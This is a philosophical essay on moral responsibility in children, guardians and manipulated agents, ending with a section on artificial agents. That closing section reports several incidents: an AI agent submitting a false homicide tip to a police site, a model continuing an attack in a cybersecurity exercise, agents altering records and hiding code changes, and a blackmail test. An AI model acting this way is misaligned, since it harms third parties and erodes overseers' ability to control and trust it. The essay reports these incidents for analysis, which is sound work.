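Judges had already criticised the presumption. In 1994 a court tried to discard it in the case of a twelve-year-old caught tampering with a motorcycle, but the House of Lords restored it a year later. One complaint was that it favoured children who had not been taught right from wrong, and that these children were the most likely to offend. Favouring them seems less perverse if Watson is right that upbringing affects how fair it is to blame someone.

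The developmental studies support part of the government's case. Most ten-year-olds can tell an accident from a deliberate wrong, and most probably know that breaking a windscreen is serious. But the presumption was only about knowledge. A ten-year-old may know that she should not throw the stone and still be bad at stopping herself, and neither the old rule nor its abolition took account of that. A presumption about self-control would fit the evidence better. It would also be harder to rebut, because the prosecution would have to show that the child could have stopped herself in the heat of the moment.

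Abolishing the presumption also removed a protection for children who are slower than their peers, whatever the average ten-year-old understands. When the evidence left it unclear what a particular child had understood, the presumption protected her. Now a slower child depends on someone noticing that she is behind.

### Gillick and Roper

Under English law, people aged 16 and 17 have been able to consent to medical treatment as adults do since 1969. For children under 16, the ability to consent depends on the particular decision. In the *Gillick* case, decided by the House of Lords in 1985, a mother unsuccessfully challenged official guidance that allowed doctors to give contraceptive advice to girls under 16 without telling their parents. Under the resulting test, a child under 16 can consent if she has enough understanding and intelligence to grasp fully what the doctor proposes. A thirteen-year-old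 might therefore be able to consent to having a broken arm set but not to a risky heart operation.

*Gillick* is about who may decide, not who is to blame, but it bears on what a guardian is responsible for. The judges drew on Lord Denning's earlier statement that parental authority "starts with a right of control and ends with little more than advice". If a child can validly consent to a treatment on her own, her parent is not at fault for failing to prevent it. The same should hold for other decisions that parents no longer have the authority to make.

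English courts do not apply the idea consistently. In 1992 the Court of Appeal held that a court could override a sixteen-year-old girl's refusal of treatment for anorexia, even if she was competent to decide. Refusing a treatment usually takes no more understanding than accepting it, so capacity alone cannot explain why refusal is treated differently. The judges were protecting her from the consequences of her choice.

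In *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that states may not execute anyone for a crime committed before the age of 18. Justice Kennedy wrote that adolescents are more impulsive than adults, more open to pressure from others, and less settled in character.

Yet Christopher Simmons, at 17, planned a burglary and a murder and told his friends they could get away with it because they were minors. He and a younger boy tied up a woman and threw her from a bridge. A gap between reasoning and self-restraint gives little reason to excuse a crime planned in advance. Kennedy accepted that some people under 18 may be mature enough to deserve the heaviest punishment. But he doubted that courts could reliably pick them out, and he feared that the brutality of a murder would distract jurors from the defendant's youth. This is a good argument for a fixed age limit when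 the penalty is death, because nobody can undo a mistaken execution, but a much weaker one when the penalty is a fine.

Justice Scalia, dissenting, accused the American Psychological Association of changing its position. It had told the court in an earlier case that adolescents were mature enough to decide about abortion, and now it argued that they were too immature to face execution. Laurence Steinberg and colleagues answered in 2009 that both claims could be true. *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* summarises their evidence, from more than 900 people aged 10 to 30. Logical reasoning and memory matured by 16, but self-control and concern for the future did not mature until the 20s. A girl deciding about an abortion usually has days to think and can talk to a doctor first, so she can draw on the abilities that mature earlier.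 This argument is weaker for planned murders, which also allow time to think.

### Minimum ages in 2025 and 2026

Most countries set a minimum age below which nobody can be convicted of a crime. The most common age in Europe is 14, which is also the lowest that the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child recommends. Several governments have recently raised or lowered theirs.

| Place | Minimum age | Latest change or decision |
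|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | 10 | Government declined to raise it in December 2025 |
| Scotland | 12 | Raised from 8 in 2020 |
| Germany | 14 | None recently |
| Sweden | 15, but 14 for serious crimes | Lowered for serious crimes in 2026 |
| Victoria | 12 | Raised from 10 in 2025 |
| Australian Capital Territory | 14, but 12 for four serious crimes | Raised from 12 in July 2025 |
| Northern Territory | 10 | Parliament voted in October 2024 to lower it from 12 |

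Much of Australia still has the presumption that England abolished. Victoria wrote it into statute for children of 12 and 13 when it raised its minimum age. In the Australian Capital Territory, prosecutors can charge a child of 12 or 13 with murder or one of three other serious offences, but must prove that the child knew the conduct was wrong.

The general minimum age of criminal responsibility is 10 in Australia's Northern Territory and 14 in the Australian Capital Territory, a gap that differences in children's maturity cannot explain. The Northern Territory raised its age to 12 in 2023 and reversed the change after an election, without new evidence about ten-year-olds. But minimum ages do not have to match the age at which children become morally responsible. Legislators may reasonably decide that prosecuting a twelve-year-old does more harm than good even if she deserves some blame.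 In Germany, where the minimum age is 14, a thirteen-year-old who deliberately breaks a neighbour's windscreen cannot be guilty of a crime, but the neighbour can still expect her to be sorry.

Lower ages for serious crimes are harder to justify. People often commit violent crimes when they are angry, frightened or trying to impress their friends, and young people's self-control lags furthest behind adults' in those situations. Defenders of lower ages can plausibly argue that a twelve-year-old sees more easily that killing is wrong than that fraud is, but the maturity gap gives legislators as much reason to raise the age for violent crimes as to lower it.

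The law can allow for gradual change more easily in sentencing than in conviction. Angola, for example, reduces both minimum and maximum sentences by two thirds for offenders aged 14 to 16, and by half for those aged 16 to 18. These steps are crude, but a court that misjudges a young person's maturity does less damage by setting a slightly wrong sentence than by wrongly convicting her.

### Yaffe: no say over the law

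All these rules seem to assume that children deserve leniency because they are immature. The legal philosopher Gideon Yaffe rejected that assumption in *The Age of Culpability* (2018). He argues that children deserve lighter punishment because they cannot vote. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A person is criminally culpable to the extent that her crime shows she gave too little weight to the legal reasons against it.
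2. The stronger those reasons are, the more culpable she is for neglecting them.
3. The law gives stronger reasons to people who have a say over it than to people who do not.
4. Children have no such say, because they cannot vote.

Yaffe argues that a child is less culpable than an adult for the same crime because children have less say over the law. This argument has an advantage over appeals to immaturity. A court that is lenient because adolescents are impulsive has to explain why it should also be lenient to a calm sixteen-year-old with more self-control than most adults. On Yaffe's account, she is still less culpable because she has no more say over the law than other people her age.

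Yaffe's argument for leniency, that children have no say in the law, doesn't explain why everyone considers a five-year-old less culpable than a seventeen-year-old, who has no say either. He needs another explanation, and the obvious one is capacity. His view would also make leniency depend on election law. Austrians have voted at 16 since 2007, but Austria still treats offenders of 16 and 17 as juveniles. On Yaffe's account, Austrians of that age lost this reason for leniency when they got the vote, although they were no more mature than before.

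Adults without a vote raise a similar problem. A Danish tourist who robs a shop in Boston has no say over the laws of Massachusetts, and few people think he deserves a shorter sentence for that reason. Yaffe could reply that the tourist chose to come, whereas a child does not choose where she grows up, but that would not cover a refugee who had nowhere else to go.

The third premise is most convincing for offences that exist only because a legislature created them. A seventeen-year-old who breaks a curfew for minors can fairly complain that she had no part in making it. The premise is much less convincing for murder, because her reasons not to kill someone don't seem to grow stronger when she gains the vote. Yaffe means the reasons that the law adds to moral ones, but for murder the moral reasons seem to matter far more to her culpability.

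Yaffe's argument also does not cover blame outside the law. The neighbour's complaint about his windscreen does not depend on a statute, so the girl's lack of a vote gives him no reason to be less angry. But a similar idea applies to rules at home. A child who helped make the rules of a game has less excuse for cheating than for ignoring a bedtime that her parents simply announced.

### Franklin-Hall: the beginning of a life

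Franklin-Hall offers another reason to treat young people differently from equally competent adults. He starts from a conflict between the liberal view that anyone with fairly modest competence should run her own life, since a higher standard would exclude many adults, and the liberal hope that education will achieve far more than that. Most adolescents are competent enough years before they finish school, so if only competence mattered, parents and teachers would have to give up their authority at about fourteen.

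He resolves this by looking at a person's life as a whole. He thinks authority over the direction of one's life, including work, family and values, matters most. An adolescent who has to wait a few years for that authority, and knows she will get it, does not lose the chance to lead a life of her own. The same restrictions would interrupt the life a thirty-year-old had already built. A parent can therefore be right to overrule a sixteen-year-old more readily than her twenty-two-year-old brother, even if the sixteen-year-old is more mature.

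Adults may stop a teenager from leaving school to train as an athlete, because plenty of other good lives remain open to her, but they may not make her act against her deepest moral or religious convictions. The restrictions must also be likely to benefit her. Within these limits the argument is persuasive, and it explains better than capacity does why an English court might accept a sixteen-year-old's consent to treatment but override her refusal.

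The argument does not extend easily to blame. Franklin-Hall accepts that an adolescent with a very short life expectancy should get adult freedoms sooner than her peers, since she is not at the beginning of her life in the same sense. Suppose two equally mature fifteen-year-old girls throw stones at a neighbour's car, and one is dying. If being at the beginning of life reduced blame, the dying girl would be more to blame than her friend, which is plainly wrong. Adults can ask a girl to wait for control over her own life because waiting is meant to benefit her, but having a long life ahead of her does not reduce the neighbour's loss.

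Stage of life matters more for the guardian's responsibility. If parents keep their authority over a sixteen-year-old who could manage without it, they also keep some duty to use it. A parent who can still forbid her to go out with certain friends is partly responsible when she and those friends break windscreens, however mature she is.

It also gives courts a reason to limit the lasting effects of punishment. Franklin-Hall values adolescence partly because it lets people try out different ways of living before having to commit to one. A criminal record that keeps a girl out of teaching or nursing rules out adult lives she has not yet had the chance to choose. A court can hold her fully to blame for the windscreen at sixteen and make her pay for it, while still preventing employers from finding out about it when she is twenty-five.

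## Whether an agent can own values that others gave it

Suppose the girl who threw the stone is now twenty-five. She has an adult's judgement and self-control, and after a week's thought she cracks the same neighbour's windscreen again. From the age of three, her father taught her that the neighbours are contemptible and that an insult calls for revenge. She has thought about his lessons and agrees with them. Few people would excuse her. But she did not choose her father, and by the time she could judge his lessons, she was judging them by standards she had learned from him.

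Her father may still have derivative responsibility for the damage because of how he raised her. If responsibility is not a fixed sum, his responsibility does not reduce hers. It is harder to say whether she can be fully responsible when the values that led her to throw came from someone else.

### Secret implanting and ordinary upbringing

Galen Strawson argues that nobody is ever "ultimately" responsible for anything. People choose what seems to them worth choosing. To be ultimately responsible for a choice, a person would also have to be responsible for the fact that it seemed worth making. That would take an earlier choice about what to care about, which would depend on what seemed worth choosing then, and so on. Only someone who had created herself could stop the regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes one reply, that this standard is too demanding and that being able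 to change oneself may be enough for responsibility. Strawson's argument also applies equally to everyone, so it cannot explain why some ways of acquiring values seem to excuse people and others do not.

Alfred Mele's best-known example of acquiring values in a way that does excuse the agent is about two philosophers, Ann and Beth. *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (Hakli and Mäkelä, 2016) quotes it in full. Ann happily works twelve hours a day, seven days a week. Beth is equally talented but cares more about other things, for reasons she has refined over many years. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he secretly hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann and brainwashers to give Beth the same values and erase any that compete with them. Beth now loves long days in the office, and when she reflects on her values, she endorses them as Ann would. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous,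 meaning that she governs herself, and that Beth is not. Since the two are now psychologically alike, he concludes that autonomy depends partly on a person's history.

One difference between Beth and the neighbour's daughter is that the dean destroyed values Beth already had and bypassed her ability to judge the new ones, whereas a three-year-old has few values to destroy and little ability to judge new ones. But a scientist who implanted values in a newborn would not have bypassed any such ability either.

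Mele imagines a devil who creates an agent with certain values already in place. The devil bypasses nothing, but Mele still calls the values compelled if the agent cannot shed them, meaning her psychology gives her no way to drop or greatly weaken them. In his view, a person does not authentically hold a compelled value unless she arranged the compulsion herself.

Ordinary upbringing usually leaves more room for change. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes on his tyrannical father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a few years of bloodshed he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he had believed in and becomes a peace activist. If a friendship with the neighbour's son could similarly have changed the daughter's mind, her contempt is not compelled. But some good upbringings also produce values that people cannot shed. A man whose parents raised him to be kind may be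 unable to become cruel, and we still praise his kindness. Mele therefore needs another way to distinguish what the devil did from what the kind parents did.

Derk Pereboom doubts that there is a relevant difference between being manipulated and being shaped by ordinary causes. He describes four cases in which a man called Plum kills someone called White after the same selfish reasoning. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning directly with a device like a radio. In the second, they only program him at the start of his life. In the third, social and cultural influences determine his character, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine everything. Pereboom thinks that Plum is plainly not responsible in the first case and that no step to the next case makes a relevant difference, so he is not responsible in the fourth either. Michael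 McKenna argues in the opposite direction. If an ordinary person can be responsible even when earlier causes determine his actions, and the cases do not differ in any way that matters, then Plum is responsible in all of them.

### Mele's zygote case

There is no brainwashing in Mele's later example. A goddess called Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. Her universe is deterministic, so its state at any moment and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens afterwards. Diana knows that state and those laws, and she works out which zygote, if placed in a woman called Mary, will develop into someone who brings the event about. She assembles that zygote atom by atom and places it in Mary. It becomes Ernie, who grows up to have excellent self-control. Thirty years later he thinks carefully, judges that a certain action is best and does it, which brings about the event.

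Suppose the event is the breaking of a windscreen. Nobody has interfered with Ernie's thinking since his conception, and he never had other values for anyone to erase. Mele uses the case to build an argument:

1. Because of how Diana made his zygote, Ernie is not responsible for anything he does.
2. In a deterministic universe, no difference between Ernie's origin and anyone else's matters to responsibility.
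3. So in a deterministic universe, nobody is responsible for anything.

The conclusion challenges compatibilists, who think that people can be responsible even if determinism is true. Many reject the first premise and accept that Ernie is responsible. Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed* (2011), supports this reply with the case of a couple, John and Mary, who conceive Ernie in the usual way. Even if they do so intending him to do a particular thing thirty years later, their intention seems irrelevant to whether the adult Ernie is responsible for doing it. Fischer thinks the same is true of Diana's intention. Harry Frankfurt likewise saw no paradox in the idea that a manipulator might create a morally free agent.

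This reply is easier to accept if we judge Diana separately. She planned the damage and caused it as she intended, so she is to blame for it, much as Stringer is in Blomberg's story about revenge. Someone who feels that Ernie must be innocent may be noticing how guilty Diana is and assuming that this leaves less blame for him. That may not explain the whole feeling, because it is also disturbing that Ernie was bound to do what she wanted. But in a deterministic universe everyone is bound to do what they do, and compatibilists have already accepted that this does not excuse them.

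The first premise may also be too strong. Patrick Todd suggested that Ernie lacks responsibility for at most the one action that Diana planned. According to Gudmunsen's thesis *Artificial Moral Agency*, Mele had proposed a version that avoids this problem, in which Diana plans everything Ernie will ever do.

Other philosophers reject the second premise. Robyn Repko Waller argues that Ernie deserves less blame than an ordinary person because Diana intended him to act as he did and intervened to make sure of it. Gudmunsen doubts that intentions matter so much. Suppose Diana also foresees that carrying the child will change Mary's values and lead her to do something twenty years later. Diana does not intend this, but she still seems to have manipulated Mary.

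Even if Waller is right, few children could use her argument as an excuse. The father may have hoped that his daughter would despise the neighbours, but he could not have known that at twenty-five she would throw a stone, and nothing he did guaranteed it.

### Fischer and Ravizza on taking responsibility

Fischer and Ravizza agree with Mele that history matters, but they locate ownership somewhere else. What a person has to own is the mechanism that leads to her action, such as her ordinary practical reasoning. She need not have chosen the values it works with. She makes the mechanism her own by taking responsibility for it, which involves three things:

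1. She sees herself as the source of her behaviour, in that her choices have effects in the world.
2. She accepts that she is a fair target of other people's reactive attitudes for how she uses this power.
3. She bases this view of herself on her evidence in an appropriate way.

Children acquire this view gradually. A toddler finds that pushing a cup makes it fall. Later her parents get cross when she pushes it on purpose but not when she slips, and she learns that their reactions depend on what she meant to do. By about ten, she may expect a neighbour to be angry if she breaks his windscreen, and also think his anger is fair. She doesn't have to take responsibility formally or think about any of this before each act. Once she has taken responsibility for acting on her own reasoning, that reasoning is hers on later occasions too.

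This explains why Beth differs from a child. Beth took responsibility for her old way of making decisions, and the brainwashers replaced it with one she has never had the chance to make her own. The twenty-five-year-old daughter has made decisions in much the same way since childhood and knows that others will blame her for them. It also explains why Fischer excuses Plum when neuroscientists steer his thoughts, but not when they only programmed him at the start of his life. In the second case, he thinks, the reasoning can still be Plum's own.

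In *Initial Design, Manipulation, and Moral Responsibility* (2021), a critical notice of a book by Mele, Fischer calls for a *positive* historical condition, which requires that something happened in the agent's past, such as her taking responsibility. A negative condition requires only that certain things, such as brainwashing, did not happen. The positive condition suits children better, because a newborn has not been brainwashed but does not yet own any way of making decisions.

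The first of the account's three weaknesses is that people could escape responsibility by refusing to see themselves as responsible. A spoiled sixteen-year-old may sincerely think that nobody has any business being angry with her, and a philosophy student may become convinced that blame is never fair. Fischer and Ravizza accept that someone who really did not see herself as responsible would not be responsible. They can add that most people who deny their responsibility in argument still accept it in daily life, as the student does when she apologises for being late. This reply is plausible for the student but less so for the spoiled girl, whose attitude seems to be part of what we blame her for.

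Another problem is that a brainwasher could implant the right view of oneself along with the new values. Fischer and Ravizza say that a view implanted through electronic stimulation would not be based on the person's evidence in the appropriate way, but they do not fully explain what "appropriate" means. If it only means "without manipulation", they are relying on the distinction they set out to explain. Beth could also meet the condition without further brainwashing. After a month of happily working late, she may notice that her decisions still have effects and that colleagues still hold her to her promises. She could then take responsibility for her new way of deciding on good evidence, although the dean would still have chosen what she cares about.

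The third weakness is that the child's evidence may mislead her. She learns that she is a fair target of blame mainly from adults blaming her, and they start before she is fully responsible. If their early blame is only pretence, as Vargas suggests, it misleads her. Fischer and Ravizza's account is stronger if parents blame her sincerely but expect less of her than of an adult. She can then correctly see herself as a fair target of mild reproach at five and of more serious blame later.

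### Haji and Cuypers on instilling values

Fischer and Ravizza say little about which upbringings go wrong. Haji and Cuypers (2008) take up that question in a book on responsibility and the philosophy of education. They start from a person's "evaluative scheme", which includes the standards she uses to assess reasons, her long-term goals, her ways of deliberating and her motivation to act on all of these. Parents inevitably supply a child's first scheme, because she has no earlier values by which to choose it. Haji and Cuypers therefore ask whether the scheme is authentic in relation to her becoming responsible for what she does later, rather than whether it is authentically hers in itself.

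On this view, a first scheme must meet three conditions. It must contain whatever the child needs to become responsible. It must not contain anything that would prevent her from being responsible for later acts that come from it. And her parents must not have instilled it by a method that would prevent her from being responsible for those acts.

The first test requires parents to instil some morality in a child. *Moral Education, Moral Responsibility, and Deontic Morality* argues that they have to give her at least the concepts of right, wrong and obligatory. A parent who refused to teach any moral views, so that her child could choose her own later, would leave the child without the means to choose. A child raised with an overwhelming urge to hit back would fail the second test, because she could not control the acts that came from it. The third test excludes methods such as terrorising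 a child until she cannot question what she has learned, even if the lesson is good.

The daughter's first scheme may pass all three. Contempt for the neighbours is a bad value, but she can resist acting on it. Her father probably did not damage her ability to question it if he taught it by sneering at them over dinner, but he may have done so if he beat her whenever she said something nice about them. On this account, then, parents can give a child terrible values and the child can still be responsible for acting on them. This seems right, since otherwise the children of racists could never be to blame for their own racism.

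It also shows why the word "authentic" may add little. To apply the tests, we must already know what prevents people from being responsible, and the clearest examples are lack of control and lack of understanding. A capacity theorist could object to an overwhelming urge or a terrified mind on those grounds without mentioning where the values came from. But the tests are still useful to parents and teachers, because they are about what to do to a child now.

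Children also take many moral beliefs on trust, which raises a different worry about whether the beliefs are theirs. Alison Hills describes Eleanor, an adult who decides that eating meat is wrong only because a reliable friend says so. Many philosophers think something is wrong with forming a moral belief this way, though they generally make an exception for children. Hills thinks the problem is that Eleanor may not understand why eating meat is wrong, and so may fail to see what else follows from it. Andreas Mogensen thinks instead that such beliefs do not express who the person really is. Both explanations fit a four-year-old who knows only that her parent forbids throwing stones. By twenty-five, she can own a belief she first accepted on trust, provided she has come to see reasons for it.

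### Hakli and Mäkelä on engineered values

Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible often name an ability that robots lack, such as feeling emotions. Engineers can reply that they will build that ability into later robots. Hakli and Mäkelä suppose, for the sake of argument, that a robot is conscious, has emotions and can reflect critically on its values. They argue that it might still not be responsible, because of where these abilities and values came from.

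Hakli and Mäkelä apply Mele's idea of compulsion to robots. A robot needs some objective before it can do or learn anything. In reinforcement learning, for example, it learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and the programmers decide what earns the reward. The robot may behave in ways that surprise them, but the objective still guides what it learns, and Hakli and Mäkelä think the robot cannot shed it. They conclude that the objective is compelled, like the values the devil gave his creature, and that this undermines the robot's responsibility for whatever it does as a result.

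Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, repeat the argument and extend it to some philosophers' suggestion that a person and a machine working together could form a group agent, with the machine partly responsible. They reply that if robots cannot be moral agents, they cannot be partly responsible either.

But babies also start with wants they did not choose. An infant who did not want food, comfort or company would have little reason to learn anything. These wants guide her later learning, and she will probably never lose them. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot reply that the cases differ because engineers gave the robot its objective and evolution gave the infant hers, since they follow Mele in holding that compulsion need not come from an agent. If unsheddable starting points undermine responsibility for everything that develops from them, no child will ever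 become responsible.

Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate a similar objection, that genes and upbringing make human beings what they are. They reply that what matters is the kind of determination, and that people can be autonomous in a deterministic universe if their choices come from their own authentic values. Gudmunsen points out that this answers the view that determinism rules out responsibility. It does not explain how engineering differs in kind from growing up.

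Their own story of the soldier's son suggests a difference between people and robots. The son could give up his father's values, whereas they doubt that a robot could do anything similar. But he gave them up because bloodshed made him uneasy, and he had not chosen to feel that way. If a robot could drop particular goals because they clashed with something more basic in its design, it would be in much the same position. If it could not, it would have less control over its values than he had, and that would be the reason to excuse it, not the fact that it was manufactured.

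Gudmunsen tries to save part of the argument by proposing that a person is not responsible for an action if its causal source is something that another agent did. The proposal adapts work by Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias, who define the causal source of an action as whatever has the strongest and most stable causal connection with it. When you travel home from work, for example, the source is normally your decision to go home. If you had decided differently, you would have gone elsewhere, and once you had decided to go home, you would still have done so in many other circumstances.

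This account fits children better than Hakli and Mäkelä's argument does. The daughter would not have thrown the stone if she had decided against it, while a different upbringing might or might not have stopped her, so she is more likely to be the source of the act. Gudmunsen allows that upbringing may be the source of some habits and tastes, and that a child whom a cult indoctrinates from birth may be responsible for much less than other people are. Designers are usually the source of what their machines do, and in those cases the machines are not responsible. But Gudmunsen thinks an artificial agent could be responsible if an evolutionary process had shaped its behaviour more than any designer's choices had.

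This view draws an odd distinction between changes in values caused by agents and those caused by anything else. Mele imagines Beth's values changing because she passes through an electrical field, with no dean involved, and sees no difference from brainwashing. Gudmunsen accepts that Beth could be responsible after the field but not after the dean's plot. By the same reasoning, a boy who turned cruel after a head injury could be responsible for his cruelty, while a boy whose stepfather had carefully trained him to be just as cruel would not be. Most people would want to know how well each boy could now control himself.

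Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, also compares design to secret manipulation, but he allows that design's influence can vary in degree. People build a machine to achieve some goal, and they could not rely on it unless its design limited what it would choose. Courtenage concedes that a very general design might leave a machine free enough to be responsible. He compares this to the philosopher Garnett's suggestion that people can be responsible despite the influence of others if that influence stays below some threshold. He does not say where the threshold for machines would be.

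Parents seldom have anything like an engineer's control, though some try to get it. A father who keeps his daughter at home, chooses everyone she meets and punishes her for every doubt is trying to fix how she will turn out. If he succeeds, she may be less to blame for the windscreen at twenty-five than a woman whose father taught the same contempt but let her argue with him and make her own friends. The daughter who was kept at home would probably become more responsible for what she does after a few years away from her father, once she had met people who thought differently and had a real chance to change her mind.

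## Whether responsibility could pass from people to artificial agents

Companies now let artificial agents work on the open internet, where they can do harm that nobody specifically chose. Some writers suggest raising these agents much as parents raise children, giving them more freedom as they show they can handle it. If that worked, the agents might one day be responsible for what they do, and the people in charge of them would have less to supervise.

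A recent incident involving an AI agent did less damage than a stone thrown at a windscreen. On 18 July 2026 the American AI company Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model, which is a program that learns from huge amounts of text to write text of its own. A language model becomes an agent when people connect it to tools such as a web browser. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to think up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on a site that collects tips for the Philadelphia police about unsolved murders. The model filled in and sent the page's form, suggesting that it might know something about a case.

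The false homicide tip mentioned seeing someone who matched a description but gave no name or contact details, according to Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The website's records listed it as spam, and it never reached the police. They learned of it only on 7 October, more than eleven weeks later, when Anthropic told them, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

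### Developer, deployer and user

Three parties usually share supervision of an artificial agent. The developer trains the model and can retrain or withdraw it. The deployer builds it into a product, chooses its tools and decides which actions need a person's approval. The user gives the agent a job and is often the only one who could immediately notice a problem. In the Philadelphia test Anthropic filled all three roles, so it is unusually easy to say who was in charge.

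Suppose instead that a travel agency had built a booking assistant on the same model, and a customer had told it to try out a few websites. Anthropic would know most about how the model tends to behave but nothing about this customer. The agency could have stopped the assistant from sending forms without approval. The customer could have watched it, but had little reason to expect it to write to the police. Anthropic, the agency and the customer are in much the same position as the mother, the grandfather and the babysitter of the child with the stone, and we can ask what each of them knew and could have prevented.

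Responsibility is harder to assign when more parties are involved. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that one agent may combine a model from one company, further training by a second and data from a third. They compare finding the responsible party to the machine-learning problem of tracing a mistake to the part of a system that produced it, so that engineers can adjust that part. If nobody has the job of receiving complaints, the mistake is likely to happen again.

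*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) describes two ways to design an agent, and the choice affects what the user and the developer are each responsible for. A proxy agent copies its user's attitude to risk, while an off-the-shelf tool has an attitude that the developer sets or tightly limits. In the paper's example, Nate and Kate both value dinner at a fashionable restaurant more than twice as much as dinner at a mediocre one. The fashionable restaurant takes no reservations, and each has about an even chance of getting in. Nate would take the chance, but Kate would book a table at the mediocre place. If Kate's assistant takes the chance because she told it to be bold, she can hardly complain to the developer, though she can if the developer made all its assistants bold.

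### Owners and guardians

Leibo and colleagues also distinguish owning an agent from being its guardian. An owner mainly has rights, such as the right to sell, change or destroy what she owns, and others hold her responsible when it does damage. A guardian mainly has duties to the one in her care and must manage its affairs for its benefit. Parents are guardians in this sense, and so are the people who act for the Whanganui River in New Zealand, which became a legal person in 2017.

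A parent therefore has a duty to her neighbour to keep her child from cracking his windscreen, and a duty to the child to leave her some room to play. The owner of an artificial agent has only the first kind of duty. After the false tip, Anthropic restricted some of its models' internet access during testing and began changing their training. An owner may make such changes whenever they seem safe and useful, but a guardian would also have to ask whether they were good for the model. Unless models have interests of their own, companies are their guardians only in the limited sense of having authority over them and a duty to supervise them.

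Leibo and colleagues doubt that either status is enough. An owner may avoid liability by arguing that she neither controlled nor foresaw the agent's particular decision. There may also be no owner or guardian who can be found. An agent that earned enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner died, and people can hide their control of an agent behind anonymous companies.

For such cases, Leibo and colleagues propose sanctioning the agent itself, as maritime law does with ships. When a ship causes damage and its owners are out of reach, a court can seize the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could likewise seize an agent's money or cancel a registration it needs to trade. They also suggest a fund like the Roman *peculium*, money that a master set aside for a slave's business and that capped the master's liability.

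These measures would help to get victims paid, and they make sense for an agent that really has no owner. But an agent is not to blame just because a court has taken its money, any more than a ship is to blame for a collision because it has been sold. Leibo and colleagues would reject this distinction between paying and being to blame, because they think being a person, even in the moral sense, is a status that communities confer to solve practical problems. A neighbour with a new windscreen may still want to know whether anyone did wrong, and he cannot learn that from the sale of a ship. With the Roman fund, a company can also lose only what it has put in, so it has less reason to worry about larger harms.

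### Can a language model answer for itself?

On Nyholm's account, a responsible agent can understand criticism and defend or change its conduct by appeal to principles. The self-driving cars he wrote about in 2017 could not do this. A language model in 2026 can defend what it did, concede a point, apologise and revise its plan, often more fluently than a ten-year-old. Many models would meet Nyholm's standard if it concerned only what an agent can say.

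Artificial agents may still fail to qualify as responsible if what they say has too little to do with what they do. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) argues that when a model criticises its own answer, the same statistical process produces both the answer and the criticism, so the criticism is not independent evidence of what went wrong. The paper acknowledges that people are also poor at explaining their own behaviour, but holds that a person has a stake in making sense to herself, which pushes her to bring her conduct into line with what she says.

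A model can also state a reason and not act on it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that one of its models kept attacking in a cybersecurity exercise while acknowledging that the harm might well be real. In some incidents, models did try to stop. The model that continued seems to have been, in Fischer and Ravizza's terms, receptive to the reason without reacting to it. That failure to react would not by itself excuse the model, just as it does not excuse the weak-willed shoplifter.

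The model's ability to change its conduct is more doubtful. It can change course during a task when someone objects, but the numbers that training set inside it normally stay fixed while people use it. After the task, the objection has no effect unless someone stores it in a file for the model to read later or uses it in further training. A ten-year-old who promises not to throw stones again may break her promise, but she has some control over whether she keeps it, which a model that apologises for a false tip does not have over what it will do next week.

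### Whether models learn reasons or only cases

The four-year-old who knew the rule about stones saw nothing wrong with throwing a toy brick. Developers have the same trouble with models that learn to behave well in one kind of case but behave badly in the next. Anthropic's post *Claude's new constitution* (2026) describes a document that sets out how Claude should behave and explains the company's intentions and the reasons behind them. Anthropic uses the document in training and accepts that Claude's outputs may not always live up to it.

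In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tested such teaching on older Claude models. After they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved results on that test but not in separate audits.

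This resembles the difference between a child who has learned "no stones" and one who has learned why. Advising other people is very different from facing a dilemma oneself, so something more general than a list of cases must have carried over. It could have been an understanding of reasons or a broad habit of sounding and acting like a well-behaved assistant. The two would look alike in most tests and lead to different behavior only where the habit gives the wrong answer.

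Later results are less encouraging. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Jack Lindsey of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". He reported that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Case studies that Anthropic published in July 2026 describe agents altering records and hiding changes to code, even though the company had made substantial progress on an earlier test involving blackmail. Some kinds of training generalize better than others, but developers cannot yet rely on a model to apply what it learned in one setting to another.

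The blackmail test also raised the question of who was to blame for Claude's upbringing. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Maybe me too’*, reports that Elon Musk accepted some of the blame for Claude learning to blackmail from online stories about evil AI. Someone who writes such a story may have contributed to what the model learned, but the company that trained the model, not the writer, had authority over its training and a duty to supervise it.

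### Consciousness and sanctions

Philosophers also disagree about whether an agent has to be conscious to be responsible. Leibo and colleagues reject a tradition that uses consciousness to decide both whom we must protect and whom we can hold responsible. Fischer and Ravizza's conditions for responsibility do not mention consciousness, but McGeer's seem to require it, since an agent that experiences nothing can hardly experience blame as a form of moral address.

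Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue that words that would show remorse in a human being are not reliable evidence of remorse in a model, which has learned from a great deal of human writing about remorse. They take no position on machine consciousness. Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, think a true subject must know its own mental states directly, though they accept that nobody can verify this from outside.

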